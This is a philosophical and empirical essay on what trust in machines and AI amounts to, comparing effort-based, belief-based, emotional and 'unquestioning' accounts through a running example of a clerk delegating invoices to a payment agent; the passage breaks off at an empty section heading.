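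Taddeo's main argument for treating trust as a property is that a relation between two parties would be too general. If trust involved only A and B, someone who trusted an eBay seller to deliver a parcel would also have to trust him as a lawyer or an astronaut. This counts against a two-place relation, but many philosophers already treat trust as a three-place relation that includes the task, which avoids the problem just as well. The better reason to adopt her view is that it draws attention to how trust changes the way the work is done. The clerk and a suspicious colleague may both give the agent a hundred invoices to pay, but the clerk closes the month's accounts while the agent works, and her colleague watches the agent.

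Taddeo even proposes a measure of trust based on effort. If x is the level of resources the trustor uses, from 0 to 1, the level of trust is

y = (1 − 2x)³

Someone who uses no resources has the maximum trust of 1, someone who uses half has a trust of 0, and someone who uses all of them has the maximum distrust of −1. The exponent can be any odd number. A higher exponent represents a friendlier setting, where the same amount of supervision is a stronger sign of doubt. If the clerk spends a tenth of her resources on the agent, her trust is 0.51 with an exponent of 3 and 0.33 with an exponent of 5.

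Taddeo chose this curve to express an inverse relation between effort and trust, and did not fit it to data. It also measures people's trust poorly, because how much they check depends on more than trust. A clerk who has no time to check would score 1 even if she expected trouble, and one whose auditors make her check every payment would score low even if she expected none. The model's rational programs don't have this problem because they stop supervising only when the other program's record justifies it.

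When Taddeo extends the model to people, she leaves open how they judge trustworthiness and what they gain by trusting. She compares two customers who let their banks pay their bills automatically. One has read reviews of her bank, met an employee and seen the bank pay every bill so far. The other picked a bank at random because he did not want to think about bills. Taddeo says both trust their banks. Yet her general definition requires the trustor to consider the trustee trustworthy, and it is not clear that the second customer has considered this. She also defines trust as advantageous to the trustor, which is a problem if the second customer's bank turns out to be bad. He has saved effort either way, so the narrower claim that trust saves effort is easier to defend than the claim that trust is advantageous.

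Trusting a technology saves effort, but in *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly*, Taddeo warns that people may "trust and forget" it until something goes badly wrong. Her example is COMPAS, a program that saved American courts effort in estimating whether defendants would reoffend. Its errors harmed the defendants. The news organisation ProPublica found that it had wrongly rated as higher risk 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend within two years, compared with 23% of the white ones.

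### Trust measured in money

Experimental economists also measure trust by what people do. Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced the standard method, now known as the trust game, in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History* (1995). Two strangers each receive 10 dollars and never learn who the other is. The first player can send the second any part of her 10 dollars, and the experimenters triple whatever she sends. The second player can then return any part of the tripled sum, and the game ends. If she sends 5 dollars, he receives 15. If he returns 7, both end up with more than they started with, but he can also keep all 15.

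A purely selfish second player would return nothing, so a first player who expected this would send nothing. In the original experiment, 30 of the 32 first players took the risk and sent something. They sent 5.16 dollars on average and got back 4.66.

Researchers treat the amount sent as a measure of trust and the amount returned as a measure of trustworthiness. But players may also send money because they are generous, or because they enjoy gambling and accept odds that would put others off. Experimenters can estimate the generosity by having some players send money to people who cannot return any.

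Researchers have also run versions in which the second player is a machine, but Everett and colleagues note that AI systems are unlikely to value money as people do. Sending money to a human player is an act of trust because that player is tempted to keep it. A program that always returns half has no such temptation, so the first player is only guessing at a rule. If the program's winnings go to its owner, the first player may be deciding whether to trust the owner. If nobody gets them, the decision may depend on whether the first player minds the experimenters keeping the money.

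The game also leaves out competence. Anyone can return 7 dollars, so the first player has to think only about what the second will want to do. The clerk mainly has to consider whether the agent will make a mistake, such as misreading an invoice, since it has no wish to keep the firm's money. Observing whether people delegate a task that a machine might get wrong is therefore more informative about their trust in machines than the game is.

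### Following a robot through smoke

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues, describes an experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology in which much more seemed to be at stake for the participants. A robot led each participant to a meeting room. It went straight there for half of the 26 participants, but for the other half it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. Once the participant was in the meeting room with the door closed, the experimenters filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. When the participant came out, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The way they had come in was also open and marked with an exit sign.

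All 26 people followed the robot, including those who had seen it get lost a few minutes before. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

If trust consists in action, all 26 trusted the robot completely. But the two groups had very different grounds for trusting it and still behaved the same way, which suggests that something other than the robot's record was guiding them. Robinette and colleagues suggested that in an emergency people may have treated the robot as an authority, lacked the time to think, or assumed that a university would not put them in danger. In earlier experiments with simulated emergencies on a screen, people were less willing to follow a robot that had made mistakes. That fits the idea that time pressure or the presence of a real robot mattered, although the two kinds of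 study also differed in other ways.

The result is good evidence of misuse, because people followed a robot they had reason to doubt. It is much weaker evidence of how they regarded the robot. Everyone acted alike, so we cannot tell from their behaviour who had confidence in it and who followed it nervously because they had no better idea.

### What else produces the same behaviour

The main objection to the action view is that people rely on machines for reasons that have little to do with trust. One reason is workload. Everett and colleagues report that people are more likely to trust AI when a demanding task leaves them less attention to spare. But they may just be more likely to go along with it, since a tired clerk can accept the agent's payments without thinking any better of the agent. People may also rely on an agent out of habit if it is on by default and switching it off takes effort.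 And some people have no alternative, like the claimant whose benefit depends on a program's score.

People may also delegate to avoid blame. Everett and colleagues cite a dice experiment in which participants behaved more dishonestly when they could hand the decision to an algorithm whose workings were hidden. They wanted to profit without cheating in person. Similarly, a manager who wants to pay suppliers late might rely on an agent to schedule the payments so that nobody can accuse him of choosing the delay.

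People's stated trust in an AI system does not always match whether they use it. Many studies that Everett and colleagues reviewed found people who said they trusted an AI system but did not use it. They may be anxious about new technology or see a high risk in using it. There is also newer and more limited evidence, including the study of moral advice mentioned earlier, of people using AI systems they say they do not trust. Everett and colleagues recommend that policymakers not treat the use of AI as evidence that the public trusts or accepts it.

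A defender of the action view could answer that the questionnaires are at fault, because someone who says she trusts an agent with her invoices but never gives it one may be mistaken about herself. This is sometimes true, and it is a fair reason to prefer evidence from choices in which people have something to lose. But it does not account for a clerk who would happily delegate and cannot log in, or for one who delegates under orders. The evidence from moral advice has a different weakness, because changing one's mind after hearing advice is not the same as handing over a task. Everett and colleagues point out that other researchers describe such changes as persuasion rather than trust.

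Defenders of this view can also count only some acts of delegation as trust. Taddeo's definition requires that the trustor chose the trustee because she considered it trustworthy, which excludes the clerk under orders and the claimant. But this brings in the trustor's reasons, which Castelfranchi and Falcone try to spell out as beliefs. It is simpler to use "delegation" and "reliance" for the act and to treat the act as evidence of trust. That evidence is stronger when fewer other things could have led to the act.

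### Telling trust from mere use

To test whether trust affects reliance, an experimenter has to vary what people know about the machine and hold the other causes of reliance fixed. Suppose two groups of clerks process the same invoices and can either pay each one by hand or delegate it to an automated agent. One group learns that the agent gets 99% of such invoices right, and the other that it gets 95% right. Both groups have the same amount of time, lose the same pay for an error and are equally good at paying invoices by hand. Delegating an invoice and keeping it each take one click, and neither is the default. Nobody tells the clerks which to choose, and neither group can check or undo a payment.

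At 200 euros per error, the first group should delegate and the second should not. If both delegate equally often, their choices do not depend on the agent's accuracy, and the experimenter should look for another cause. If the first group delegates more, the difference comes from what they learned about the agent. The experimenter would still need to ask the clerks how they regard the agent to find out whether they have only updated their estimate of its accuracy or also feel differently about it. Some clerks should answer these questions only after choosing, in case the questions change what people do.

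The experimenter can learn more about each clerk by varying the cost of an error. Suppose a clerk delegates an invoice when an error would cost less than 400 euros and handles it herself when an error would cost more. The threshold at 400 euros is 98%, so she is acting as if the agent were 98% accurate. The experimenter can compare that figure with the accuracy she states in a questionnaire and with the agent's actual record. The method assumes that she knows her own error rate and cares only about average cost. A clerk who dislikes any chance of a large loss may switch at a different point from a bolder one with the same opinion of the agent. To allow for this, the experimenter can offer her the same choice with a lottery with stated odds in place of the agent. If she accepts the lottery at 98% but refuses the agent when its record is equally good, her attitude to risk does not fully explain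 the refusal.

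## Trust as a belief about what the machine will do

If the clerk gives the agent an invoice when an error would cost little but keeps it when an error would cost more, her choices suggest how accurate she thinks the agent is. On the cognitive view of trust, her trust is that estimate of its accuracy. It doesn't include how she feels about the agent or whether she ever gives it an invoice.

Diego Gambetta's 1988 definition is the usual starting point. The *World Database of Trust*, a collection of definitions, quotes him as calling trust "a particular level of the subjective probability" that another party will perform a particular action. The trustor makes this estimate before she can monitor the action, or regardless of whether she ever can, and the action has to affect her own actions. *Trust as an intrinsic good, moral reason to trust* (Cohen, 2023) also quotes Gambetta as saying that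 we say we trust someone when the probability is high enough for us to consider cooperating with him. So trust comes in degrees, but whether the clerk would say she trusts the agent depends on how much an error on the invoice would cost. Believing that the agent is 98% accurate is enough for an invoice where an error costs 200 euros, but not for one where it costs 2,000.

### Interests and contracts

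Gambetta's definition leaves open why the trustor expects the action. Hardin (2004), in *Internet Capital*, gives one answer, which he calls trust as encapsulated interest. Two people in an ongoing relationship do things for each other. If one is quite sure that the other values the relationship enough to want it to continue, she trusts him because he has a strong reason of his own to look after her interests, though he may still let her down.

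The payment agent has no interests, so the clerk can apply this account only to its maker. If the maker gives the agent away in the hope of selling the firm other software, it has a reason to keep the payments correct. The clerk can then expect the maker to repair faults that nobody has found yet, which she could not infer from the agent's record. That reason weakens if the firm can no longer switch to a competitor. It may also differ between customers, so on Hardin's account one firm can trust the maker and another distrust it without either being mistaken.

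The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone can value a relationship for the wrong reason. In its example, an employer treats the women who work for him reasonably well only because he wants to keep them around for his sexual daydreams. He is reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his reason. Similarly, the agent's maker could get every payment right while selling information about the firm's suppliers. The clerk may then be wrong to trust the maker with the data, even if it can be trusted with the payments.

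Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, therefore ask researchers to state what a user trusts a system to do. They call this a contract, whether written or merely expected. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it. A user trusts the system if she perceives it as trustworthy in that respect and accepts vulnerability to what it does. This definition combines the cognitive view and the vulnerability view. They apply it only when the user attributes intent to the automation, and otherwise speak of reliance.

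When a system's contract is to give correct answers, Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust depends less on its average performance than on whether users can tell its correct cases from its incorrect ones. They imagine a program that sorts cases into two classes and is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. An explanation then reveals that it is right on 90% of one kind of case and 10% of another, and that the two kinds are equally common. Its accuracy is still 50%, but users can now accept its answers on the first kind, reverse them on the second, and be right 90% of the time. Similarly, the clerk may know an agent's average accuracy and still have difficulty telling which of its answers are correct.

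### What the belief rests on

Lee and See hold that trust rests on beliefs about a machine's performance, process and purpose, which are also the three things they want users to know about. They show that the grounds for trust in fourteen earlier works fit these three categories. For example, ability corresponds to performance, integrity to process and benevolence to purpose.

These beliefs support different predictions. Suppose a supplier sends a credit note, which states that the supplier owes the firm money. The agent has never handled one, so the clerk cannot use its past performance to predict what it will do. If she knows that it pays whenever the amount matches the order, she can predict that it might pay the supplier that money. If she knows only that its makers built it to pay invoices, she still has a reason not to give it the credit note.

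People often acquire these beliefs in sequence. Lee and See describe a study by Shoshana Zuboff in which workers adapting to new technology first relied on trial and error, then came to understand how it operated, and finally had faith in it. Trust can be fragile when it rests on one ground and quite stable when it rests on several. A clerk who knows only the agent's record may give up on it after two wrong payments in a row. A colleague who also knows how it reads invoices may see that the two invoices had illegible account numbers and keep using it for legible ones.

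Jacovi and colleagues make a similar distinction between intrinsic trust, which comes from a system's reasoning, and extrinsic trust, which comes from its behaviour. A patient may have intrinsic trust in a doctor who cites respectable studies, or extrinsic trust in one with a long record of correct diagnoses. Intrinsic trust requires the user to understand how the system actually reasons and to already have some idea of what good reasoning about the task looks like. A layman can follow a short chart of yes-or-no questions to a medical diagnosis without knowing whether the questions are sensible. Extrinsic trust requires the system to be tested on cases like those the user will bring to it.

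### Calibration, resolution and specificity

If trust is an estimate, it can fit the machine well or poorly. Lee and See distinguish three aspects of this fit. To illustrate them, suppose that the agent is 99% accurate on the half of the clerk's invoices that have a standard layout and 95% accurate on the other half, which are irregular. Its average accuracy is still 97%.

The clerk is well calibrated on irregular invoices if she puts the agent's accuracy on them at 95%. If she puts it at 99%, she overtrusts the agent. She then expects delegating an irregular invoice to cost 2 euros in errors, but it costs 10 on average, while paying the invoice herself would cost 6.

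Resolution is how precisely her trust separates different levels of capability. If she believes the machine is 99% accurate on standard invoices and 95% accurate on irregular ones, her trust differs by the same four points as its accuracy. If she believes it is 97% accurate on both, her trust has no resolution, even though she has the average right. The table gives the average cost of several pairs of beliefs for a hundred invoices, fifty of each kind.

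| Believed accuracy, standard | Believed accuracy, irregular | What she delegates | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | Standard invoices | 400 euros |
| 97.5% | 96.5% | Standard invoices | 400 euros |
| 99% | 99% | Everything | 600 euros |
| 96% | 96% | Nothing | 600 euros |
| 95% | 99% | Irregular invoices | 800 euros |

The clerk who swaps the accuracies for the two kinds of invoice correctly believes that the average is 97%, but she still does worse than if she had never used the agent. The clerk who believes the accuracies are 97.5% and 96.5% has poor resolution but loses nothing, because both beliefs fall on the right side of the 97% threshold. She would lose money if an error cost 400 euros. The threshold would then be 98%, so she would pay every invoice by hand at an average cost of 8 euros, although the agent could handle the standard ones for 4.

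Specificity is how closely trust follows what a particular part of the machine can do, or what the machine can do at a particular time. Suppose the agent also enters each payment in the firm's accounts and puts 90% of them under the right heading. A clerk whose trust has high functional specificity expects ten wrong entries in a hundred and looks for them, while one who trusts the whole program at 97% expects only three. Temporal specificity matters when the machine's capability changes. If the bank alters its payment form, the agent's accuracy might fall to 90% for a week in which a hundred invoices arrive. A clerk who adjusts her trust pays the invoices herself, which costs 600 euros on average, while one who still goes by the yearly figure lets the agent pay them and loses 2,000 euros to errors.

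Too little trust can be harder to correct than too much. A clerk who distrusts the agent delegates nothing to it, so she gets no evidence that could change her mind, whereas if she overtrusted it she would eventually see wrong payments, if someone found them. Hardin's earlier paper, *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust* (1992), describes the same problem between people. Bad experiences may lower their trust and so leave them fewer opportunities for mutual gain.

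### When trust is mistaken

The best argument for the cognitive view is that it makes clear when trust is mistaken, which is when the belief about what the trustee will do is false. A willingness to be vulnerable and the act of handing over an invoice are neither true nor false. We can call them unwise, but only by comparing them with what the trustee was likely to do, which is what the belief is about. A clerk who thinks the agent is 99% accurate on irregular invoices when it is 95% accurate is wrong by four percentage points. One wrong payment does not prove this, since a 99% accurate agent would also make mistakes, but a long enough record can.

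A belief may also be reasonable but false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust justified when it is rational, for instance because good evidence supports it, and well-grounded when the trustee really is trustworthy. If a clerk trusts the agent after carefully studying its record, and the agent's maker installs a faulty update overnight, the clerk's trust is still justified in the morning but no longer well-grounded.

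Trust can also be right by luck. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. In their example, a user trusts a system because it has an attractive interface. Developers with large budgets tend to produce both attractive interfaces and accurate systems, so this user will often be right. But she would trust a worse system just as much if it had the same interface, so her trust is unwarranted even if the system never fails.

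To test for this, Jacovi and colleagues propose that experimenters measure users' trust, make the system better or worse, and measure trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted. But the result depends on what users can find out between the two measurements. Suppose the clerk trusts the agent because of a thorough audit. If an experimenter secretly damages the agent, her trust will stay the same, even though she trusted it because its accuracy had produced a good audit result. The experimenter would need to repeat the audit and show her the result before concluding that her trust was unwarranted.

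*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) tries to separate these overlapping terms. It treats warranted trust as mostly appropriate, but allows for appropriate trust that is not warranted, as when a user trusts a system because its interface is attractive and the system happens to be accurate. Trust in a contract, by contrast, does not imply appropriate trust, because a user can be convinced that a system will do what its makers promised for reasons unrelated to whether it can.

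### Prediction and certainty

Critics object that the cognitive view describes prediction, not trust. Immanuel Kant's neighbours supposedly set their clocks by his daily walk, but it would be odd to say they trusted him to take it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories that reduce trust to an assessment of risk do not try to distinguish it from mere reliance. Cohen objects that such theories involve no relationship between the two parties. The trustor estimates the odds and acts, and the trustee may never know he was involved. In Cohen's own account, trusting someone means relying on a commitment he has accepted, typically a promise.

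Gambetta's definition does exclude some predictions. A clerk who is sure that a supplier will cheat her does not trust it to cheat, because the definition covers only actions that benefit her or at least do her no harm. But Kant's neighbours benefited from his punctuality, so the definition still counts their prediction as trust, and the objection succeeds as a point about trust between people.

A commitment matters less for the clerk, because she cannot ask a payment program to accept an obligation, and to decide about the next invoice she needs a prediction. It becomes relevant when she asks how long the prediction will hold. She may have noticed that the agent never pays the same invoice twice. If its makers promised this, they have a duty to preserve it when they update the program. If it is an accident of the current version, the next update could remove it without anyone breaking a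 promise. Jacovi and colleagues chose the word "contract" partly because it implies the developer has such an obligation.

Certainty is as much a problem for this view as for the vulnerability view, because if trust is a probability, it is highest when the trustor has no doubt at all. Yet Hardin says it would be pointless to speak of trust in someone who is acting at gunpoint. The philosopher Lawrence Becker concludes that this cognitive kind of trust is ultimately indistinguishable from knowledge and power. *Trust, Distrust, and Power* replies that he oversimplifies, because people often have power over others, or know their interests, without trusting them as a result. The gunman in Hardin's example has power over the other person and also knows that person's interests.

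That reply shows that knowledge and power are not enough for trust, but it does not explain why trust should disappear at the top of the scale. The strength of the clerk's belief is separate from how much depends on it. If her estimate of the agent's accuracy rises from 97% to 99.9%, her trust grows while her expected loss per invoice falls from 6 euros to 20 cents. Her trust does not vanish at any point, but whether she trusts the agent matters less and less.

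### Trusting beyond the evidence

People sometimes seem to trust someone without believing that he will do what they trust him to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example from the philosopher Victoria McGeer, in which parents lend their teenager the family car although they think he may well abuse their trust. They hope that being trusted will gradually make him more responsible. Holton argued in 1994 that people can decide to trust in this way. Deciding to believe something is much harder, so if he is right, trust cannot simply be a belief.

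A defender of the cognitive view can say that the parents are relying on their son without trusting him, and that their belief is about the effect of giving him responsibility. This is consistent, but most people would describe the case differently, since the parents would naturally say they had trusted him with the car.

Trusting a payment agent does not make it more reliable. The clerk may still have a reason to delegate more than her beliefs support, because she could learn how accurate the agent is. Suppose she puts its accuracy on irregular invoices at 95% but is unsure of that figure. If she lets it pay twenty of them, she expects to lose 80 euros compared with paying them by hand, but she may find that it is more accurate than she thought. She can run this experiment without believing that the agent will do well, so it is not a counterexample to the cognitive view.

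The sociologist Guido Möllering makes a more general criticism in *Trust without knowledge* (2013), objecting that Hardin stays within a "perceived trustworthiness paradigm". As Cohen describes Möllering's account, people who trust suspend their doubts and act as if there were no risk, sometimes out of habit. Two clerks might both put the agent at 97%, but one might forget about the other 3% while her colleague keeps worrying about it. Möllering can say that only the first clerk trusts the agent, whereas a theory that equates trust with the estimate implies that they trust it equally.

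### What questionnaires record

People filling in questionnaires on trust in machines usually rate how far they agree with a series of statements. "The system is reliable" describes the machine, "I feel comfortable using it" describes a feeling, and "I would let it make a payment that I could not check" describes a willingness to be vulnerable. A clerk could agree that the system is reliable and still refuse to let any machine handle money. If trust is an attitude or a willingness, the first statement therefore measures perceived trustworthiness, which is at most a reason for trust. On Gambetta's view, however, perceived trustworthiness is very close to trust itself, so whether the first statement belongs in the questionnaire depends on how trust is defined.

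Even on his view, the item is a poor measure. If the clerk rates the agent's reliability at six out of seven, we cannot tell whether she overtrusts an agent that is 95% accurate. It would be better to ask how many of the next hundred irregular invoices she expects it to pay correctly. The difference between her answer and the agent's record measures her calibration, and asking separately about standard invoices also measures her resolution. She may not have had a number in mind before we asked, but even a rough number can be checked against the agent's record.

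Other scales measure a general tendency to trust, and a high score does not necessarily mean that someone trusts too much. Lee and See report that people who score high on Julian Rotter's Interpersonal Trust Scale are no more gullible than others. They also cite an experiment by Indramani Singh and colleagues that used a scale of complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, participants who scored high on complacency detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, though they say this needs further study.

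Jacovi and colleagues argue that asking people whether they trust a system on a trivial task does not measure trust, because they neither depend on the system nor lose anything if it fails. They judged that only two or three of the seven sets of language tasks in ERASER, a collection for research on explanations, were both laborious enough for people to need a machine's help and serious enough for an error to do harm. One task that qualified was to read an article about a clinical trial and work out whether the treatment had made a significant difference. They estimated the labour crudely, from the length of the texts.

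## Trust as an emotional attitude, and whether a machine can be its object

Suppose the agent pays a supplier twice. The clerk may be annoyed, as she would be with a jammed printer, or feel let down, as she would by a colleague. She could lower her estimate of the agent's accuracy by the same amount in both cases, so that estimate doesn't explain the difference. Philosophers who regard trust as an emotional attitude take feeling let down as a sign that she trusted the agent, and mere annoyance as a sign that she only relied on it.

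### Disappointment and betrayal

Baier proposed a test for distinguishing trust from mere reliance in *Trust and Antitrust*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, people who trusted someone can feel betrayed, or at least let down, whereas people who merely relied on something can only feel disappointed. An alarm clock that breaks disappoints its owner without betraying him. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, illustrates the distinction with a teacher who notices that someone passes his door every day at five minutes to noon and starts using this as his signal to leave for class. If she stays at home one day and he is late, he cannot reasonably criticise her, though he could if she had promised to knock and then forgot.

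For Baier, it is fitting to feel betrayed when one has relied on the trustee's goodwill. Someone who counts on another person's selfishness, or on a habit that person keeps up out of indifference, may predict wrongly but has not been betrayed.

Whether someone feels betrayed is an imprecise test of whether they trusted. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, describes trusting a student to attend an online office hour. When the student does not appear, Viehoff feels slightly annoyed, but "betrayal" would be far too strong a word. The parents who lend their teenager the car while half expecting him to misuse it would probably not feel betrayed either. A clerk who shrugs at a double payment may therefore still have trusted the agent.

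### Optimism about another's goodwill

The philosopher Karen Jones made the emotional side of this view explicit in *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996). She places "an attitude of optimism about the other person's goodwill" at the centre of trust, together with optimism about that person's competence. She adds that the trustor expects the trustee to be "favorably moved by the thought" that the trustor is counting on him. Jones includes this expectation because people sometimes object to being trusted. For example, a man whose acquaintance treats him as a close friend does not mind that she thinks well of him, but he may mind that she is counting on him.

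Jones calls this optimism affective because, like an emotion, it affects what a person notices and how she interprets it. Suppose the agent gets five of a hundred irregular invoices wrong. A clerk who is fond of it blames three of the errors on bad scans and doesn't count them. She concludes that the agent is 98% accurate on such invoices and expects to save 2 euros on each one she delegates. But bad scans will keep arriving, and at the agent's true accuracy of 95%, she loses 4 euros on each invoice she delegates. A colleague who dislikes the agent counts all five errors, plus five correct payments that went out a day late. He puts its accuracy at 90% and starts to doubt it on standard invoices too, where it would save him money.

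On the cognitive view, this filtering distorts trust, but for Jones it is part of trust. Between people it is useful, because anyone who questioned a friend's loyalty after every lapse would soon lose friends. It is harder to defend when the trustee is a payment program, because the clerk's charitable reading preserves no relationship and only delays her discovery of the errors.

Critics have mostly attacked the part about goodwill. The philosopher Onora O'Neill observes that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting her goodwill. Conversely, a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill but does not trust the victim. Jones herself later gave up the idea. Much trust doesn't involve goodwill in the sense of friendly feeling, and she worried that widening the term to cover conscientiousness and the like would make it "a meaningless catchall".

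Jones's later account keeps only the responsiveness. When someone counts on a trustworthy person to do something, she treats that as a reason to do it. In a thought experiment that Nguyen describes, Jones shows why this matters by imagining a world where people are rational, moral and completely transparent to one another, but nobody ever acts because someone else depends on them. They could live safely and predict each other well, but they could not directly enlist one another's help with their own plans.

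The clerk is in a similar position with a simple payment program. She can predict what it will do, but it will process an invoice the same way whether or not her job depends on the payment. An agent that takes instructions in ordinary language might behave differently if she wrote that a payment was vital to her. That would look like responsiveness, although her message may only have changed the input to a calculation.

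### Feelings as a route to trust

In psychology, Daniel McAllister drew a related distinction in a 1995 study of working relationships among 194 managers and professionals. Cognition-based trust in a colleague rests on evidence that he is competent and dependable, while affect-based trust rests on an emotional bond of mutual care and concern. A manager can have the first without the second if, for instance, her colleague always delivers on time but she would never tell him her troubles.

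Lee and See brought feelings into the study of automation, describing three processes by which trust develops. In the analytic process, a person reasons from what she knows about the machine. In the analogical process, she relies on its category or reputation, as when a clerk trusts a new program because other software from the same maker works well. The affective process consists of her emotional responses to the machine, and Lee and See consider it the most powerful. Reasoning takes attention that an operator often cannot spare, while a feeling of unease can make her look at a display before she has worked out what is wrong.

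Some questionnaires on trust in machines cover the emotional side of trust. One of the scales that Everett and colleagues compare has a section on faith and another on personal attachment, with statements such as "I like using the system for decision making". They also report that people with more attachment anxiety, who tend to worry about whether others will be there for them, trust AI systems less. These worries have no bearing on how accurate a system is, which suggests that people's trust in machines depends on more than evidence about them. But the finding is a correlation, and anxious people may expect more errors.

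Evidence of this kind supports Lee and See's claim that feelings influence trust more directly than it supports Jones's claim that trust is itself an affective attitude. A clerk's fondness for the agent could raise her estimate of its accuracy even if her trust were nothing more than that estimate. Jones needs cases in which a person's feeling doesn't match her estimate, such as when she believes that a machine is safe but cannot bring herself to trust it.

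### The case against trusting machines

If trust requires optimism about goodwill, the clerk can trust the agent only if it has goodwill, or if she wrongly thinks it does. Accounts that drop goodwill often lead to the same result. The philosopher Katherine Hawley holds that when we take someone to have a commitment, we trust them if we rely on them to fulfil it and distrust them if we don't. Where there is no commitment, neither attitude applies. The clerk does not rely on the office cleaner to pay her invoices, but this is not distrust, because the cleaner never undertook to pay them. A payment program has not undertaken anything either, so on Hawley's account the clerk can neither trust nor distrust it, though she can trust or distrust its maker.

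Mark Ryan applies this reasoning to AI in *In AI We Trust* (2020). Affective accounts of trust require a trustee with emotions, and normative accounts require one that others can hold responsible. He argues that AI systems meet neither requirement. They do fit what he calls the rational account, which treats trust as a prediction about performance, but he classes that as reliance, not trust. This classification will not persuade anyone who accepts Gambetta's definition, which defines trust as a prediction.

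Jones's own position is slightly less restrictive. In her 1996 paper, she says that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, which may be natural or artificial. She included artificial agents to cover bodies such as firms and governments, which have wills in a loose sense. Whether a software agent could also qualify depends on how loosely one reads "will". The clerk's program pursues a goal, but it has no concern for the clerk and so lacks goodwill toward her.

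### Trust as the end of questioning

Nguyen thinks these accounts describe only one kind of trust. People also trust things that have no will, such as climbing ropes, online calendars and the ground. Trusting something in this second sense means relying on it without thinking about whether it is reliable. Someone who trusts her calendar goes to the appointments it lists and takes an empty afternoon to mean that she has none.

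He supports this with examples from ordinary language. He quotes a trail-running manual that tells runners not to trust wooden bridges and stiles. Runners often have no other place to put their feet, so the manual must mean that they should slow down and pay attention, not that they should avoid relying on the wood. Similarly, earthquake survivors still have to stand on the ground, but some write that it betrayed them and that they no longer trust it.

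Nguyen defines trusting X to do P as having "an attitude of not questioning that X will P". The trustor tends to accept immediately that X will do P and to deflect questions about whether she should. Both dispositions come in degrees, and strong enough evidence can override them. Someone who trusts a friend on film trivia may catch him in one mistake about a cast list and still accept his other claims. She loses her trust only if minor doubts start making her check everything he says. Trust is also compatible with general doubts. In Nguyen's example, a scientist who studies how memory fails still trusts her own memory if she does not question what she remembers about breakfast.

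This attitude is useful because people have limited attention. Nguyen compares it to making a plan. A person who has decided where to eat tonight does not reconsider whenever her appetite or bank balance changes a little, though she would if the restaurant caught fire. Trust similarly lets people treat things outside themselves as settled, which helps to explain how it saves the effort that Taddeo describes.

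The account also covers distrust and neutrality. A person who distrusts icy ground tests each step. On an ordinary hiking path she may be neutral, walking without much thought but ready to look down at the first bump.

### How an object can betray

Baier's test is the main obstacle for this view, because a rope seems unable to betray anyone. Nguyen answers by pointing to how people react when their own bodies and minds fail. Someone whose memory starts to fail may feel betrayed by it, although it never promised anything and bore him no goodwill. Nguyen attributes this feeling to integration. The person had made his memory part of how he thinks and acts, and it has stopped working as a part should.

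People integrate external objects in the same way, some more closely than others. Nguyen would be annoyed if a shelf collapsed under his books, but he would react more sharply if his car's steering failed or the files on his computer rearranged themselves. Farmers depend heavily on the weather, yet they feel disappointed rather than betrayed by a drought, because the weather is not part of how they act from moment to moment, as the ground is part of how a person walks. Nguyen holds that trust in people and trust in objects are both ways of extending what one can do, and that people usually feel betrayed when either extension fails, though he does not claim that anyone may morally reproach a rope.

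The best objection is that people can stop questioning something that owes them nothing. Kant's neighbours are the standard example of mere reliance. As Viehoff observes, if they set their clocks by him without wondering whether he would appear, they trust him by Nguyen's definition. Yet Kant would wrong nobody by staying in bed. Nguyen can reply that the neighbours have only the second kind of trust, which gives them no claim on Kant. Viehoff doubts that this settles the matter, because each side offers its account as the way to distinguish trust from reliance, and the two accounts classify cases differently. Nguyen's definition also has difficulty with cases where someone seems to trust a person while checking on him.

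Viehoff suggests that surprise may be the common feature of all failures of trust. A violinist whose bow fails during a concert suddenly loses something she had every reason to expect, and she feels more than disappointment, though probably less than betrayal. This account would allow machines to be objects of trust, but surprise alone is too broad a criterion. A collapsing shelf is also surprising, yet it only annoys Nguyen.

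Nguyen's view describes the clerk's state of mind well. It explains why she can work on the accounts while the agent pays, and why a double payment might shake her more than its cost would warrant. But the older views still identify a real difference between a person and the agent. A person who has betrayed her owes her an explanation and perhaps an apology, while the agent owes her neither, even if it prints an apology on the screen.

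### Trust in the makers

One compromise is that trust in a machine is really trust in the people behind it. On this view, which Nguyen attributes to Sanford Goldberg, a person who feels betrayed by her phone is blaming its manufacturer. The clerk's feelings about the agent would then make sense, because the agent's maker can have goodwill and make commitments.

Nguyen has two replies. First, engineers who build machine-learning systems often do not understand how the systems arrive at their results, so confidence in the engineers does not extend to everything such a system does. Second, a climber cannot tell from the manufacturer's good intentions whether an old rope is still sound after years of use. Similarly, the maker of the clerk's agent may be competent and honest, but the agent could send money to closed accounts if her firm's list of suppliers is out of date. Conversely, she might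 think the maker greedy and still trust the agent with standard invoices.

In Philip Nickel's position, as Viehoff presents it, part of the attitude of trust is directed at the machine and part at its designer. A doctor who lets a diagnostic system decide something important trusts the system, because she gives it discretion and expects it to serve its purpose. If it fails, she blames the designer. Viehoff objects that if the sense of betrayal is directed at the designer, the trust probably is too.

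That objection is not decisive. A passenger stuck in a lift expected the lift to carry her, but she complains to the owner of the building. What she expects of the lift is separate from whom she holds to account, and the clerk needs to know both before she delegates. Nickel's division does not settle whether the first expectation is trust or only a firm kind of reliance.

### How people speak and judge

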